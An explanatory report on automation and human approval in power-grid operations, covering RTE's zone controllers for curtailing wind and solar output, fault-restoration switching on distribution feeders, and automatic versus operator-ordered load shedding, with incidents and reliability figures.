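A power line is congested when the flow over it would exceed its limit. Relieving congestion often means a power producer generates less and loses income, which is rarely true of a routine voltage correction. RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, has worked on two kinds of software for this problem. Its zone controllers cut the output of wind and solar farms without human approval. Its researchers have also proposed an assistant that would suggest actions to control-room operators and leave the decision to them.

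RTE's zone controllers follow from its decision to build some lines smaller or later than peak wind and solar output would require. Wind and solar farms seldom all produce at full power, so lines built for that moment would be partly idle for most of the year. RTE (2025) explains in its long-term network plan that it has taken this approach for the past five years. When a line would otherwise overload, RTE temporarily reduces the farms' output (curtailment) and compensates the producers for their losses.

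### How a zone controller works

RTE calls its controllers NAZA, for "Nouveaux Automates de Zone Adaptatifs" (new adaptive zone controllers). Each covers about ten substations on the 63 and 90 kV lines between the main grid and local networks, according to Parisot's 2025 presentation, *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*. The controller collects measurements and sends curtailment orders over RTE's existing telecontrol network (*Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems to assess the resiliency*, 2026). Most of the farms it affects connect to the distribution grid, which other companies run.

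The N-1 criterion explains why RTE wants these orders to be automatic. Suppose two lines carry wind power out of a zone, and neither can carry all of it alone. Operators could curtail the wind farms every windy day in case one line fails, or curtail them only after a failure. Waiting for a failure wastes much less energy, but it requires a fast response at any hour, possibly in several zones at once. Pham, Iovine and colleagues (2022) point out in *Advanced management of network overload in areas with Renewable Energies Sources* that lines can tolerate some overload, but only within strict limits on how long it lasts and how often it recurs.

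Parisot divides the work among three layers:

| Layer | Timescale | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Substation protection | Milliseconds | Protects people and equipment as a last resort |
| Zone controller | Seconds | Corrects overloads in its own zone, following setpoints from the layer above |
| Control centre | Minutes to days | Uses forecasts for the whole grid to choose setpoints, coordinate zones and take preventive action |

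*Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries* describes an earlier design for RTE, written before RTE built its first large batteries. In this design, a local controller sends orders to batteries and power plants every five seconds. It would act about 60 times as often as the learned programs for cooling and voltage control, which acted every five minutes, and too often for an operator to review each order.

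### Choosing how much to curtail

The controller uses model predictive control. It predicts how the lines will respond to a series of actions, picks the cheapest series that keeps them within their limits, carries out only the first action, and then measures the grid and starts again. In simplified form, with one group of wind farms and one battery, the problem is:

minimise the sum over the coming steps of c·R(t) + b·|B(t)|

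subject to:

- F(t) − r·R(t) − s·B(t) ≤ L for each line
- 0 ≤ R(t) ≤ the output available to curtail
- |B(t)| ≤ the battery's maximum power
- 0 ≤ E(t) ≤ the battery's capacity

Here R is the curtailed power, B the power at which the battery charges, and E the energy stored in it. F is the flow the line would carry without any action, and L is its limit. The numbers r and s are the reductions in flow for each megawatt curtailed or stored, respectively, and c and b are the costs of curtailment and battery use.

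*Robust MPC for temperature management on electrical transmission lines* (2018) simulates this kind of control in a 90 kV zone around Isle Jourdain in western France, where RTE expected new wind farms to cause congestion. The simulated controller could curtail 30 MW at the Bellac substation and use a 15 MW, 30 MWh battery. Suppose, for illustration, that a line there has a limit of 60 MW and would carry 75 MW. Suppose also that each curtailed megawatt lowers the flow by 0.8 MW (r) and each megawatt of battery charging lowers it by 0.6 MW (s). The battery is empty and costs less to use than curtailment, so the controller charges it at full power, which lowers the flow by 9 MW. Removing the remaining 6 MW of overload requires 7.5 MW of curtailment.

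After two hours the battery is full. The controller must then remove all 15 MW of excess by curtailment, which means curtailing 18.75 MW of generation. If the excess grew to 30 MW, the controller would need to curtail 37.5 MW, more than the 30 MW available at Bellac. The overload would then be beyond the controller's operating envelope, and only outside action could clear it before the line's protection disconnected the line.

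The 2018 design monitors each line's temperature as well as its flow. A line takes time to heat up after the current rises, so a temperature limit can allow a short overload that a fixed limit on the flow would forbid. To correct for errors in its predictions, the design applies u = u* + K(x − x*), where u* is the planned action, x the measured state of the lines, x* the planned state, and K a fixed rule for turning the difference into a correction. Engineers calculate in advance how far the real state can drift from the plan under this rule, and the plan has to stay at least that far from the limits. This margin guarantees that the lines stay within their limits, but only if disturbances are no larger than the engineers assumed.

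Unlike Grid Mind, this controller does not learn its behaviour from past data. Engineers can read each limit in the equations and test what happens when a measurement is wrong. They still need correct values for r and s, which change when someone opens or closes a switch in the zone.

### Decisions above the zone

A controller that monitors only ten substations and has no forecast cannot prepare for the next day's wind. In the pre-2020 design, a higher-level scheduler carries out the N-1 analysis and empties the battery before expected congestion so that the battery has room to charge. The scheduler also sets "capacity tunnels", which limit how much of the battery other services may use when the lines are uncongested. In Parisot's architecture, the control centre likewise handles all preventive action, and the zone controller takes only corrective action.

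*Power systems operations*, by Artelys, a software company that built a simulation platform for testing the controllers, describes a wider role for them. In this account, they curtail renewable output before and after a failure, manage batteries, or switch breakers. The two accounts are consistent if the control centre decides on the preventive curtailment and the zone controller only carries it out, but neither states this. Breaker switching is the least documented of the permitted actions, and Artelys does not say how many zones use it.

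The protection relays in Parisot's bottom layer are the last fallback. If a curtailment order does not arrive, they eventually trip the overloaded line, but its flow then moves to other lines. A grid that relies on correction after a failure therefore also depends on communication for its security. The designers linked simulators of the electrical grid, the telecontrol network and the controller to study communication faults without risking a real line.

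### Deployment since 2022

The French energy regulator's *Rapport Indicateurs smartgrids 2025* (CRE, 2025) reports three NAZA controllers at the end of 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024. CRE has set RTE a target of ten more in 2025, ten in 2026, 15 in 2027 and 15 in 2028, which would bring the total to 65. In a press release on the report, CRE (2026) said that deployment was speeding up but that curtailment must not be the only source of flexibility.

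RTE estimates that its policy of building less grid provided 18 GW of connection capacity between 2021 and 2024 and avoided about €1.8 billion of investment. Curtailment cost about €15 million a year. These figures cover the whole policy and do not show how much the controllers contributed.

RTE's use of batteries for congestion control is less advanced. In its Ringo project, RTE planned battery systems at three sites with a combined 32 MW and 98 MWh (Colthorpe, *France's grid battery 'experiments' take aim at creating market fit*). *Projects for Digital Flexibilities to Optimize the Existing and Future Physical Infrastructure* (Ogasawara, Ohno and colleagues, 2026), which has two RTE staff among its co-authors, reports that RTE integrated battery-based congestion management into NAZA and tested it during that project. RTE has also contracted 59 MW of flexibility at a substation in south-western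 France, but CRE does not expect it to be available before 2029.

The controllers can only curtail farms that accept remote orders. Most large and medium-sized sites have the equipment for this, but small solar installations generally do not. The capacity of these small installations on the network of Enedis, the main distribution company, grew from 5.5 GW in 2021 to 11.5 GW in 2024. CRE reports that in some places the controllable farms are no longer enough to clear the congestion. In 2022 it had asked RTE and Enedis to deal with this, and it says they did not plan sufficiently. By the summer of 2025 they were managing the resulting constraints case by case, for example by paying volunteers to fit control devices.

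Enedis also curtails farms for its own network, through a project called Reflex, so NAZA and Reflex could both require changes to the output of the same farm. CRE required the companies to make the two systems compatible across the country by 1 January 2026, and to publish rules for simultaneous requests by 1 September 2026.

### An assistant for the control room

Work in the control centre is growing too. RTE changed the planned output of power stations by nearly 2 TWh in 2024 to keep flows within limits, and according to its plan, this could reach 8 TWh a year in 2035. The network is also becoming less familiar to its operators. Marot and colleagues write that an operator can already need months of training and study to learn a different part of the grid, and that the usual remedies may stop working as flows become more variable.

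Their assistant would replace today's alarms and separate applications with one interface organised around tasks. It would point out a developing problem, gather the relevant information and propose actions, and the operator could question or redirect it. The researchers hope to use at least twice as much of the grid's flexibility as today and to limit the rise in operating costs, which might otherwise double, to a few percent. The paper reports no trial in which operators achieved these goals.

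The case for assistance over full autonomy rests partly on accountability and partly on a psychological theory that divides thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Marot and colleagues compare deep learning to System 1. A trained network can recognise a familiar situation and suggest a response at once, but in their view it cannot reason about causes. The operator would supply that reasoning and make the final decision. This part of the argument is weaker now, because newer AI models can work through problems step by step.

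The theory also points to a weakness in the assistant. According to the paper, System 2 usually accepts System 1's proposals without much thought. An operator paired with a fast and usually correct assistant may do the same. The researchers recommend regular training and manual problem-solving to keep operators' skills in use.

Marot and colleagues compare their proposed assistant with the five grades of train automation, which run from fully manual to unattended operation. They place it closest to the middle grade, semi-automatic operation, but put more emphasis on interaction with the operator than the train scale does. They also accept that some tasks could eventually be fully automated. Relieving a few lines by curtailment, as RTE's zone controllers do, is one such task because it is narrow and has written limits, so the two designs can coexist in one company. The zone controllers may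 also help the control room by removing repetitive work, although they take away some of the practice through which operators learn how a zone behaves.

### Warning before failure

Software that assists an operator must detect situations it cannot handle. RTE has studied this through Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that began in 2019. Each entrant submits a program, called an agent, which runs a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The agent relieves overloads mainly by changing how lines connect at substations, and it fails if it causes a blackout. A team from GEIRI North America, the institute that developed Grid Mind, won the first edition. Later editions added unexpected line outages and a larger share of renewable power.

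The 2021 edition, which Marot, Donnot and colleagues describe in *Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust* (2021), added alarms. An agent had to warn the operator ahead of time when it had little confidence in its actions, and to say which of three areas of the grid was in trouble. Each alarm used up part of an attention budget, which recovered slowly. Without the budget, an agent could have got credit for predicting every blackout by raising an alarm at every step.

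The overall score was 0.7 × the operating score + 0.3 × the alarm score. The operating score reflected the cost of running the grid, including the cost of blackouts. If the agent failed, the alarm score depended on whether it had warned of the right area at a useful time. Good operation therefore counted for more than good warnings. An agent scoring 60 for operation and 20 for alarms would beat one scoring 45 and 50, by 48 points to 46.5, although an operator might well prefer to work with the second.

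The agent kept running the grid after an alarm sounded, and no person took over. The competition therefore measured whether the agent could predict its own failure but did not test the handover. A real operator would need to understand the situation, find a remedy and carry it out in the time that remained.

In 2023 the organisers required more specific warnings, in which agents flagged the individual lines whose loss they predicted they could not handle. This is closer to how control-room operators already assess security, and they can check each warning with an ordinary N-1 calculation.

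AI4REALNET, a European research project that began in 2023 and includes RTE, has extended this work beyond power grids to railways and air traffic. It studies assistants that leave decisions to people, arrangements in which people and software learn from each other, and fully autonomous control under human supervision. Unlike the earlier paper by Marot and colleagues, the project treats autonomy as one of the options to investigate.

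### Why switching is harder to delegate than curtailment

The competitions concentrate on switching because curtailment wastes energy and costs money, while reconnecting a line at a substation costs almost nothing and may relieve the same overload. *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* notes that RTE already uses both switching and curtailment. Grid operators often design switching patterns by hand, which takes a lot of time and can miss better solutions.

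Good patterns are hard to find because the number of possibilities grows quickly with the size of the grid. At a substation with two busbars and eight connected lines or transformers, each of the eight can go on either busbar. That gives 2⁷, or 128, arrangements, since swapping the names of the busbars changes nothing. Ten such substations, about the size of one NAZA zone, have 128¹⁰ combinations, or roughly 10²¹. Most are useless or unsafe, but a program still has to rule them out. The strongest competition agents typically left the grid alone until a line neared its limit, then simulated a shortlist of actions before choosing one.

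Curtailment is a much simpler choice than switching. Cutting a wind farm's output by 5 MW usually has about half the effect of cutting it by 10 MW, so a controller can start small, measure the result and adjust. A switch can only be open or closed. Opening it redirects power along every remaining path at once, and two switching actions that each help may do harm together. Yes-or-no decisions also complicate the mathematics. *Nonlinearity handling in MPC for Power Congestion management in sub-transmission areas* uses logical variables to represent some features of curtailment and storage, which makes the controller's problem mixed-integer, meaning that some variables can take only whole values. Each switch adds another variable, and such problems can take much longer to solve, which matters when the controller has five seconds per cycle.

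A switching action can also weaken the grid while improving present flows. Splitting a substation into two busbars may clear an overload but leave a town dependent on a single line. Measured flows would then all be within limits, and operators would find the danger only by running a new N-1 analysis. Curtailing a farm, by contrast, normally leaves the grid's connections unchanged. It also affects one producer, whom RTE can compensate, whereas a change in topology may shift power onto a neighbour's lines or interfere with planned maintenance.

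If the curtailment proves unnecessary, the farm can raise its output again. Reclosing a switch is usually simple too, but not always. After the Ernestinovo coupler opened, the separation that followed lasted an hour.

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by giving a controller a short list of switching actions they have already studied, with the conditions for using each. The breaker switching that Artelys mentions could work this way. An open-ended search for a new topology is harder to approve beforehand, because nobody can inspect every arrangement the program might choose. GridOptions, a tool for the Dutch transmission operator TenneT that Viebahn, Kop and colleagues described in 2024, leaves the choice of topology to people. It searches for next-day switching plans and presents several, so operators can weigh the relief each offers against the number of changes it requires.

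## Switching distribution feeders after a fault

Transmission operators mostly leave the choice of switching pattern to people, but many local distribution companies let software switch lines after a fault without human approval. A distribution feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to homes and businesses, often a few thousand of them. Switches divide the feeder into sections, and a tie switch at its far end, normally open, can connect it to a neighbouring feeder. When a tree brings down a wire, the software can isolate the damaged section and supply the others by another route. Engineers call this fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR). It is a form of feeder reconfiguration, which means opening and closing switches to change which substation or line supplies an area.

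### From the fault to the tie switch

Suppose a feeder serves 2,000 customers and two switches divide it into three sections. The section between the substation and the first switch has 800 customers, the middle section has 600, and the section beyond the second switch, next to the tie, has 600. A tree falls on the middle section.

1. The substation's circuit breaker trips, and all 2,000 customers lose supply. Many faults clear by themselves, so the breaker usually recloses at least once. If the fault is still there, the breaker trips again and locks out, which means it stays open.
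2. Sensors locate the fault. The first switch measured a surge of current and the second did not, so the fault lies between them.
3. The program opens both switches to isolate the middle section.
4. It checks whether the neighbouring feeder has enough spare capacity for the 600 customers beyond the second switch.
5. It closes the breaker, which restores the first 800 customers, and the tie switch, which restores the last 600. The 600 in the middle wait for a repair crew.

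A manager at PPL Electric Utilities in Pennsylvania describes much the same sequence in Power Magazine's *Advanced Power Grid Sensors and Switches Reduce Downtime and Improve System Reliability*. PPL's central program draws up the plan and carries it out without human intervention.

The capacity check in step 4 doesn't always block a plan that would exceed a limit. Oracle's *FLISR Automatic Mode with Violations* describes control-room software that looks for another feeder if the preferred one would exceed its load or voltage limits. But the software may still go ahead with a plan that leaves a limit exceeded, provided the breach is no worse than it was at the same place before the fault.

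In a simpler scheme, where two feeders meet at one tie, each switch can act on its own measurements, without a master controller or a communications network, according to the trade magazine PAC World. Engineers can study every sequence such a loop might follow before putting it into service. A central program, by contrast, makes its plan after the fault, from its current map of the network. People have approved the program's rules and data in advance, but nobody has seen the particular plan.

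### Where an operator can approve

Human approval usually comes after the program has made its plan and before it sends the first command. In Oracle's fault location, isolation, and service restoration (FLISR) software, commands start about 25 seconds into the process in automatic mode, while in manual mode an operator has to start them. The utility chooses the mode for each feeder. Oracle suggests disabling FLISR where the data or field equipment are inadequate, and describes manual mode as a way to build confidence in the program's plans.

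Oracle's *Setting the System FLISR Mode* lists two further settings. One lets the program use a feeder to resupply neighbouring feeders after a fault but stops it from acting on the feeder's own faults. The other disables FLISR during load shedding, when the program could otherwise treat a deliberate disconnection as a fault and switch the customers back on. Together these settings limit what the program can do, and staff can adjust them as conditions change.

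A utility could also automate isolation but still require human approval for restoration. Closing a switch can send power into damaged equipment or towards a crew, a risk that doesn't arise when opening a switch on a dead line. This arrangement would spare the operator some work, but customers would not get power back much sooner, because restoring their supply means closing a switch, which would still need approval.

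### What a five-minute approval costs

Suppose that automatic restoration on the feeder above takes one minute, approval adds five minutes, and the repair takes 90 minutes. The restoration times are broadly in line with the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014), which reports that automatic restoration typically takes under a minute and restoration with approval takes five minutes or more.

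| | No switching | Automatic | With approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the 1,400 customers outside the faulted section have supply | 90 minutes | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| Customer-minutes without supply | 180,000 | 55,400 | 62,400 |
| Customers who count as interrupted | 2,000 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Customer-minutes that count | 180,000 | 54,000 | 62,400 |

The approval costs 1,400 × 5, or 7,000 customer-minutes. Even so, switching with approval still achieves 94% of the reduction that automatic switching does.

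The third row shows a much larger difference because of how the US power industry counts outages. Its main reliability figures count only sustained interruptions, which last about five minutes or longer. With automatic switching, the 1,400 customers have a momentary interruption and are not counted. If the switching needs human approval, they wait five minutes longer and are counted, which more than triples the number of interrupted customers.

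Utilities report these results through two indices. The System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI) is the number of customers interrupted divided by the number served, and the System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the total customer-minutes of interruption divided by the number served. For a utility with 100,000 customers, this fault would add 0.006 to SAIFI with automatic switching and 0.020 with approval. Many US states tie financial incentives to these indices, so a utility can have a strong reason to drop the approval step even where customers would barely notice the difference. Faster approval would also lower SAIFI. If an operator accepted the plan within three minutes, the 1,400 customers would have power back after four and would not count as interrupted.

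### The 2014 results and later ones

The U.S. Department of Energy collected its figures from the Smart Grid Investment Grant programme, which used 2009 economic stimulus money to help pay for 99 modernisation projects. The FLISR study covers 266 operations between April 2013 and March 2014 at five utilities, which had ten operating companies between them. With FLISR, 45% fewer customers were interrupted than the utilities estimated would have been without it, and customer-minutes of interruption were 51% lower than estimated.

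| | Cut in customers interrupted | Cut in customer-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-validated switching | 35% | 47% |
| Fully automatic switching | 55% | 53% |

Automatic switching was ahead by 20 percentage points on customers interrupted but only 6 on minutes of interruption. The five-minute threshold would produce this pattern, because a small delay can change whether a customer counts as interrupted.

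The comparison is also partly between companies. CenterPoint Energy in Houston required an operator's approval, while Duke Energy, Pepco Holdings and Southern Company ran fully automatic systems and NSTAR in Massachusetts changed from one to the other during the project. The two groups' outages also differed. Dividing the estimated minutes by the estimated customers gives an average outage without FLISR of 65 minutes in the operator-validated group and 89 in the automatic one. The study's headline totals are less reliable than its percentages. It reports savings of about 270,000 customer interruptions and 38 million customer-minutes, but its detailed tables add up to 208,000 and 18 million.

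Automatic restoration has since become routine at some large utilities. Duke Energy Florida's system covered 82% of its customers in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, according to T&D World. T&D World's *Duke Energy's Self-Healing Technology Avoided More Than 950,000 Extended Power Outages* reports that the system has saved customers nearly 6.3 million hours of outages since January 2024. More than half of that saving came during one storm, Hurricane Milton. Like the 2014 figures, these savings are estimates of outages that did not happen.

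PPL says it cut the average restoration time from two hours to two or three minutes. Under its old process, operators worked out the switching by hand and sent crews to each switch. Most of the gain could therefore come from remote control and faster fault location, whether or not an operator had to approve the switching. Where staff look for faults by hand, the search takes about 20% to 30% of the outage, according to T&D World's *The Many Faces of FLISR*. A utility can shorten that search with software that only gives advice.

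### Crews near the equipment

The clearest public account of harm during automatic restoration is *Fresno Flash Burn Incident* (2021), from Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the main utility in northern California. At 21:34 on 12 July 2021, a breaker in Fresno opened and cut off 3,380 customers. An operator sent a troubleman, a line worker who investigates outages. At 22:23 a second feeder locked out, cutting off another 1,735 customers. The troubleman saw the lights go out and saw a flash and smoke from an underground switch enclosure across the street, then drove to it and resumed contact with the operator.

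At 22:26 FLISR closed another switch, which sent power back into the failing switch. The failing switch burst, and hot oil burned the man's scalp, neck, hands and wrist. A hospital treated and released him the same day. PG&E later traced the trouble on both feeders to the switch that burst, which was 24 years old and probably low on insulating oil.

PG&E blamed its procedures, which did not require the operator and the troubleman to confirm with each other whether FLISR was running. Neither group's training explained that an operator could not disable it partway through a sequence. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that control-room staff expect to be able to take manual control when a tool misbehaves. Here they could do so only after the program had finished. PG&E's summary does not explain why FLISR's plan energised a damaged switch.

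An approval step might have prevented the injury, since the troubleman was back in contact with the operator before the switch closed. But the operator would have had to connect the plan on the screen with where the troubleman was standing, three minutes after the lockout. PG&E instead now requires operators to disable FLISR on the associated tie switches after a lockout and to keep crews away until the screen shows that the program is idle and disabled.

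Equipment can enforce part of such a rule. Schneider Electric's manual for its recloser controls lists a work tag (an electronic marker showing that people are working on the line) among the conditions that prevent automatic loop restoration from being turned on at a switch. A tag works even if the operator is distracted, but someone has to apply it first, and the Fresno troubleman was still investigating.

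### Wrong records, hidden demand and storms

A FLISR plan depends on the accuracy of the program's map of the network. If the map puts a switch on the wrong side of a junction, the program may energise the damaged section or leave customers on undamaged sections without supply. Approval is a weak safeguard against this, because the operator usually checks the plan against the same map. The dispatchers at Ernestinovo had a similar problem when their grid model treated two busbars as one.

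Operators can also accept a plan that is plainly wrong. In *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-making (IGRID)*, Burnham, Stamber and colleagues (2016) tested six operators from Green Mountain Power, a Vermont utility, on a simulator. Each worked through five outages, three of them with FLISR's advice. In one run, a software error displayed a plan for a different outage, with switching at an unrelated location. The operator followed it and took several minutes to notice the error.

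Most of the others used FLISR's plans as a guide and did the switching themselves. The researchers found no strong evidence that the advice shortened outages, but the sample was small, the software was new to the operators, and the outages with and without advice differed in difficulty. Even so, the result suggests that approval can add delay without adding a reliable check.

Solar panels make the capacity check harder. Suppose the 600 customers beyond the second switch use 1.5 megawatts, but their panels supply 0.7 megawatts of that, so the feeder was delivering only 0.8 when the tree fell. The neighbouring feeder has 1.2 megawatts to spare. Pepco Holdings' programs checked capacity against the load before the fault, so they would treat the transfer as safe. But the panels shut down in the outage and typically wait several minutes before reconnecting, so the neighbouring feeder has to carry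 the full 1.5 megawatts and is overloaded by 0.3. An operator would notice this only if the screen showed the demand the panels had been meeting, and a program with the same information could notice it faster.

Solar panels and batteries can also feed power back into a section that the utility has disconnected. Their electronics should prevent this, but crews still test and earth a line before touching it, even when the switching plan has been approved.

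Human judgement is more useful in a storm, when a second fault may follow the first. Burnham and colleagues modelled a case in which FLISR moves customers onto a neighbouring feeder that then has its own fault. In the model, an operator who waited 40 minutes for the storm to pass, and then planned for both faults together, got better results. The researchers chose the times and faults to illustrate the point and assumed that FLISR handles one fault at a time. Duke's hurricane figures suggest that automatic switching is worthwhile in storms overall, although total hours saved don't show whether it made some individual cases worse.

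In dry, windy weather, closing a switch onto a fallen wire can start a fire. PG&E therefore uses special settings in high-risk areas that cut the power within a tenth of a second of a fault. PG&E says these settings covered more than a million customers in 2022. PG&E's *Enhanced Power Line Safety Settings (EPSS) and Patrol Process* tells operators to switch off automatic reclosing and disable FLISR on the affected circuits whenever they turn these settings on. A separate PG&E procedure disables FLISR on circuits that feed high fire-risk areas. PG&E thus decides in advance whether FLISR may operate on each circuit, so operators don't have to weigh the fire risk in the minutes after a fault.

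### Moving from approval to automatic operation

NSTAR is the best-documented case of a utility that stopped requiring operator approval for restoration. Its operators had always planned and carried out restoration themselves. The company then installed 166 automatic restoration loops and tested them all in a mode where a computer proposed the switching sequence and an operator had to validate it. In 2013 it moved all 166 to fully automatic operation. The U.S. Department of Energy gives no threshold for the change, such as a number of correct plans in a row, but it reports that NSTAR's radio network lacked coverage in several places, a problem that better switching plans could not solve.

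CenterPoint was more cautious. In 2014 it wanted more experience to confirm that its field devices and central software were accurate and reliable enough, and it planned to try full automation on a few substations and feeders first. CenterPoint Energy's *2026-2028 Systemwide Resiliency Plan* (2025) promises devices "capable of self-healing" on all the lines that serve the most customers. Such devices can work with or without an operator's approval.

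The Michigan utility DTE has published more specific criteria. DISTRIBUTECH's *Pioneering ADMS-FLISR Validation* (2026), a conference abstract, describes the five-year programme DTE began in 2023 to bring FLISR to all 3,300 of its feeders. DTE tests FLISR on real faults, one function at a time. It began with fault location, was testing advice on isolation in February 2026, and will test advice on restoration next. A location counts as correct if it falls within 800 feet of the actual fault or in the same protection zone. An isolation plan has to cut off the smallest possible section. When a result is wrong or missing, engineers find out whether the cause was the network model, the measurements, a field device or the algorithm. The abstract gives no success rate at which DTE would let FLISR act alone.

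Georgia Power instead built a simulator to test its software, which let it avoid field trials. A simulator can produce rare faults on demand, but only real faults will reveal a switch whose location is recorded incorrectly. Testing therefore works best with both simulated and real faults.

### Planned switching still needs an order

Most switching on a distribution network is for planned maintenance rather than faults, and operators normally follow a written switching order for it. There is little reason to automate the decision, since no customers are waiting for power to be restored and crews will be working on the line afterwards. Remote control can still speed up the steps. PPL now uses its new switches in planned maintenance as well as after faults.

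Returning a feeder to its normal layout after a repair is planned work. The crew must confirm that the line is sound and everyone is clear before an operator re-energises it. A tie switch that closed automatically during the night may therefore need an order to reopen the next morning. Oracle's *Executing FLISR in Automatic Mode* describes a program that records its steps on a switching sheet, which operators can view while it runs and add to by hand.

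Utilities can also reconfigure feeders to reduce losses or spread load more evenly. An optimising program might search the whole network for a better layout, and its choices would be as hard to approve in advance as the transmission topology changes that RTE studies. The gain from any one change is usually small and will still be available in an hour. A five-minute approval that adds 7,000 customer-minutes of interruption after a fault would sacrifice almost none of this gain, whether the proposal comes from an optimiser or a language-model agent. Approval is also more likely to be useful here, because the operator has time to run a load calculation and ask whether a crew is on the line.

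## Load shedding: automatic relays and operator orders

Load shedding deliberately disconnects some customers to keep the rest of the power system running. It can be automatic or ordered by control-room operators. Under-frequency relays in substations cut off preset blocks of customers within a fraction of a second when the grid's frequency falls too low. Nobody approves each relay operation, because the frequency can fall too fast for that. Operators usually order load shedding when supply will be short for hours or when nothing else will relieve an overloaded line in time.

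### Two seconds to act

When demand exceeds supply, generators make up the difference from the energy stored in their spinning rotors. The rotors slow down, and the frequency falls with them. The initial rate of fall is

d × f / 2H

where d is the power deficit as a share of system capacity, f the nominal frequency and H the inertia constant, which is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the system's full capacity. With a deficit of 10%, a nominal frequency of 50 hertz (Hz) and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.1 × 50 / 8, or 0.625 Hz per second. It reaches 48.8 Hz, where Britain's relays start to act, in about 1.9 seconds if nothing else responds. After four seconds it is at 47.5 Hz, roughly where European power stations may disconnect to protect themselves. An operator who approved the shedding after ten seconds would be too late.

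Real grids usually have more time than this, because power stations and batteries raise their output as the frequency drops. A smaller deficit also slows the fall, but even at 3% the frequency reaches 48.8 Hz in 6.4 seconds, which is too short for a person to read a screen and decide. Lower inertia speeds up the fall. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says ENTSO-E recommends an inertia level of 2 seconds, at which the 10% deficit would bring the frequency to 48.8 Hz in just under a second.

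Relays shed load in stages, because cutting too much would push the frequency up and could trip generators. Suppose the first block equals 5% of system capacity and the relay and breaker need 0.2 seconds to disconnect it. The frequency drops to about 48.68 Hz in that time and then falls half as fast. If the next relays are set at 48.6 Hz, they act about a quarter of a second later, which is too soon for a person to see the result of the first stage and approve the second.

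### Britain, August 2019

At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The line soon returned to service, but the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 megawatts (MW) of output, and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant tripped, losing another 244 MW. Many small generators on local networks also disconnected. According to the official reports by the grid operator and Ofgem, the energy regulator, reserves stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz and began to reverse it. Then one of Little Barford's gas turbines tripped, removing another 210 MW.

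About 20 seconds later, 76 seconds after the lightning, the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz. Relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers, who were using roughly 900 MW. The frequency returned to normal within about five minutes, and the local distribution companies had reconnected everyone within 45 minutes.

An operator watching the screen had little reason to cut anyone off during the first minute, because the frequency was recovering. The relays could act without predicting the last trip because they only had to measure its effect. But they could not distinguish between customers, and one of the feeders they opened supplied Newcastle Airport.

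People took back control for reconnection, which went less smoothly. Distribution companies are supposed to wait for the grid operator's instruction, because restoring demand too early can pull the frequency down again. Ofgem found that UK Power Networks had begun reconnecting customers without that instruction. The company agreed to pay £1.5 million.

### When operators have to give the order

The blackout of 14 August 2003 in the United States and Canada began slowly enough for people to act. At FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, the control-room alarm software failed at 14:14 without the operators noticing. Three high-voltage lines then sagged into trees and tripped, the last at 15:41. A fourth important line, Sammis–Star, tripped at 16:05:57. The cascade then took about seven minutes to black out an area with 50 million people, disconnecting some 61,800 MW of demand.

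The two governments' task force concluded that shedding about 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped might have prevented the cascade. That is about a fortieth of the load the blackout disconnected. Operators had 24 minutes to do it after the third line failed, but nobody gave the order. They did not know how weak their grid had become, and the area had no automatic relays to shed load when the voltage fell.

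An operator who knows the grid's condition might still hesitate to cut off a city to prevent a blackout that may never come. The decision is hard to justify afterwards, because if it works, nobody sees the blackout. The task force recommended protecting operators who shed load under approved guidelines from liability and retaliation. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, makes the related point that control room operators in general may recognise a problem but not act on it if their authority is unclear or they expect to answer for the cost.

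In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas disabled power stations and the gas supply to many of them. Operators at ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, ordered 1,000 MW of load shedding at about 01:20 on 15 February and raised the total in steps to 10,500 MW by about 02:00. By then the frequency had fallen from the normal 60 Hz to as low as 59.302 Hz, just above the 59.3 Hz at which Texas's under-frequency relays start to shed load automatically. The frequency also spent more than four minutes below 59.4 Hz, and after nine minutes at that level generators could have begun to disconnect.

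The orders probably prevented a collapse, but local companies could not carry them out fairly. ERCOT decides how many megawatts each company must cut, and the company chooses the circuits. It is supposed to rotate the outages so that each area loses power only briefly. The orders peaked at 20,000 MW, and shedding continued for nearly three days. Many customers had no power for most of that time.

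An example shows why the rotation failed. Suppose a company has 100 equal feeders and excludes 50 from rotation, because they supply hospitals and other critical customers or because the under-frequency relays may have to disconnect them. If the company has to cut 20 feeders at a time, each of the remaining 50 is off 40% of the time. If it has to cut 40, each is off 80% of the time. If it has to cut 50, all of them stay off.

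Some circuits also supplied gas wells and processing plants, so disconnecting them reduced the fuel reaching power stations. The joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's mandatory reliability standards, found that most of the gas facilities it surveyed had not been identified as critical customers. An operator approving each order in the control room could not have seen this omission, because it was in lists that other people had drawn up long before the storm.

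### Who holds the authority

NERC's standards treat automatic and manual load shedding separately. Operators have the authority to shed load in an emergency. The operations standard, TOP-001, requires a transmission operator to act, or to instruct others to act, to keep its area reliable. Companies that receive such an instruction must comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The emergency operations standard, EOP-011, requires each transmission operator to have a plan for manual load shedding. A reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider region, reviews the plan.

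After Texas, NERC tightened the requirements for these plans. The plans must identify critical gas facilities and, as far as possible, keep manual shedding away from critical customers and from the circuits the automatic relays use. Overlap with the relays' circuits matters because, when the frequency collapses, the relays cannot shed load from a feeder that an operator has already switched off.

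PRC-006 covers the automatic relays. A planning coordinator, which studies the grid over a wide area, designs the scheme for shortfalls of up to 25% of the load. Transmission owners and distribution companies install the relays and in practice pick the feeders. So planners and engineers approve automatic shedding months or years ahead, and the operator on duty takes no part in the decision.

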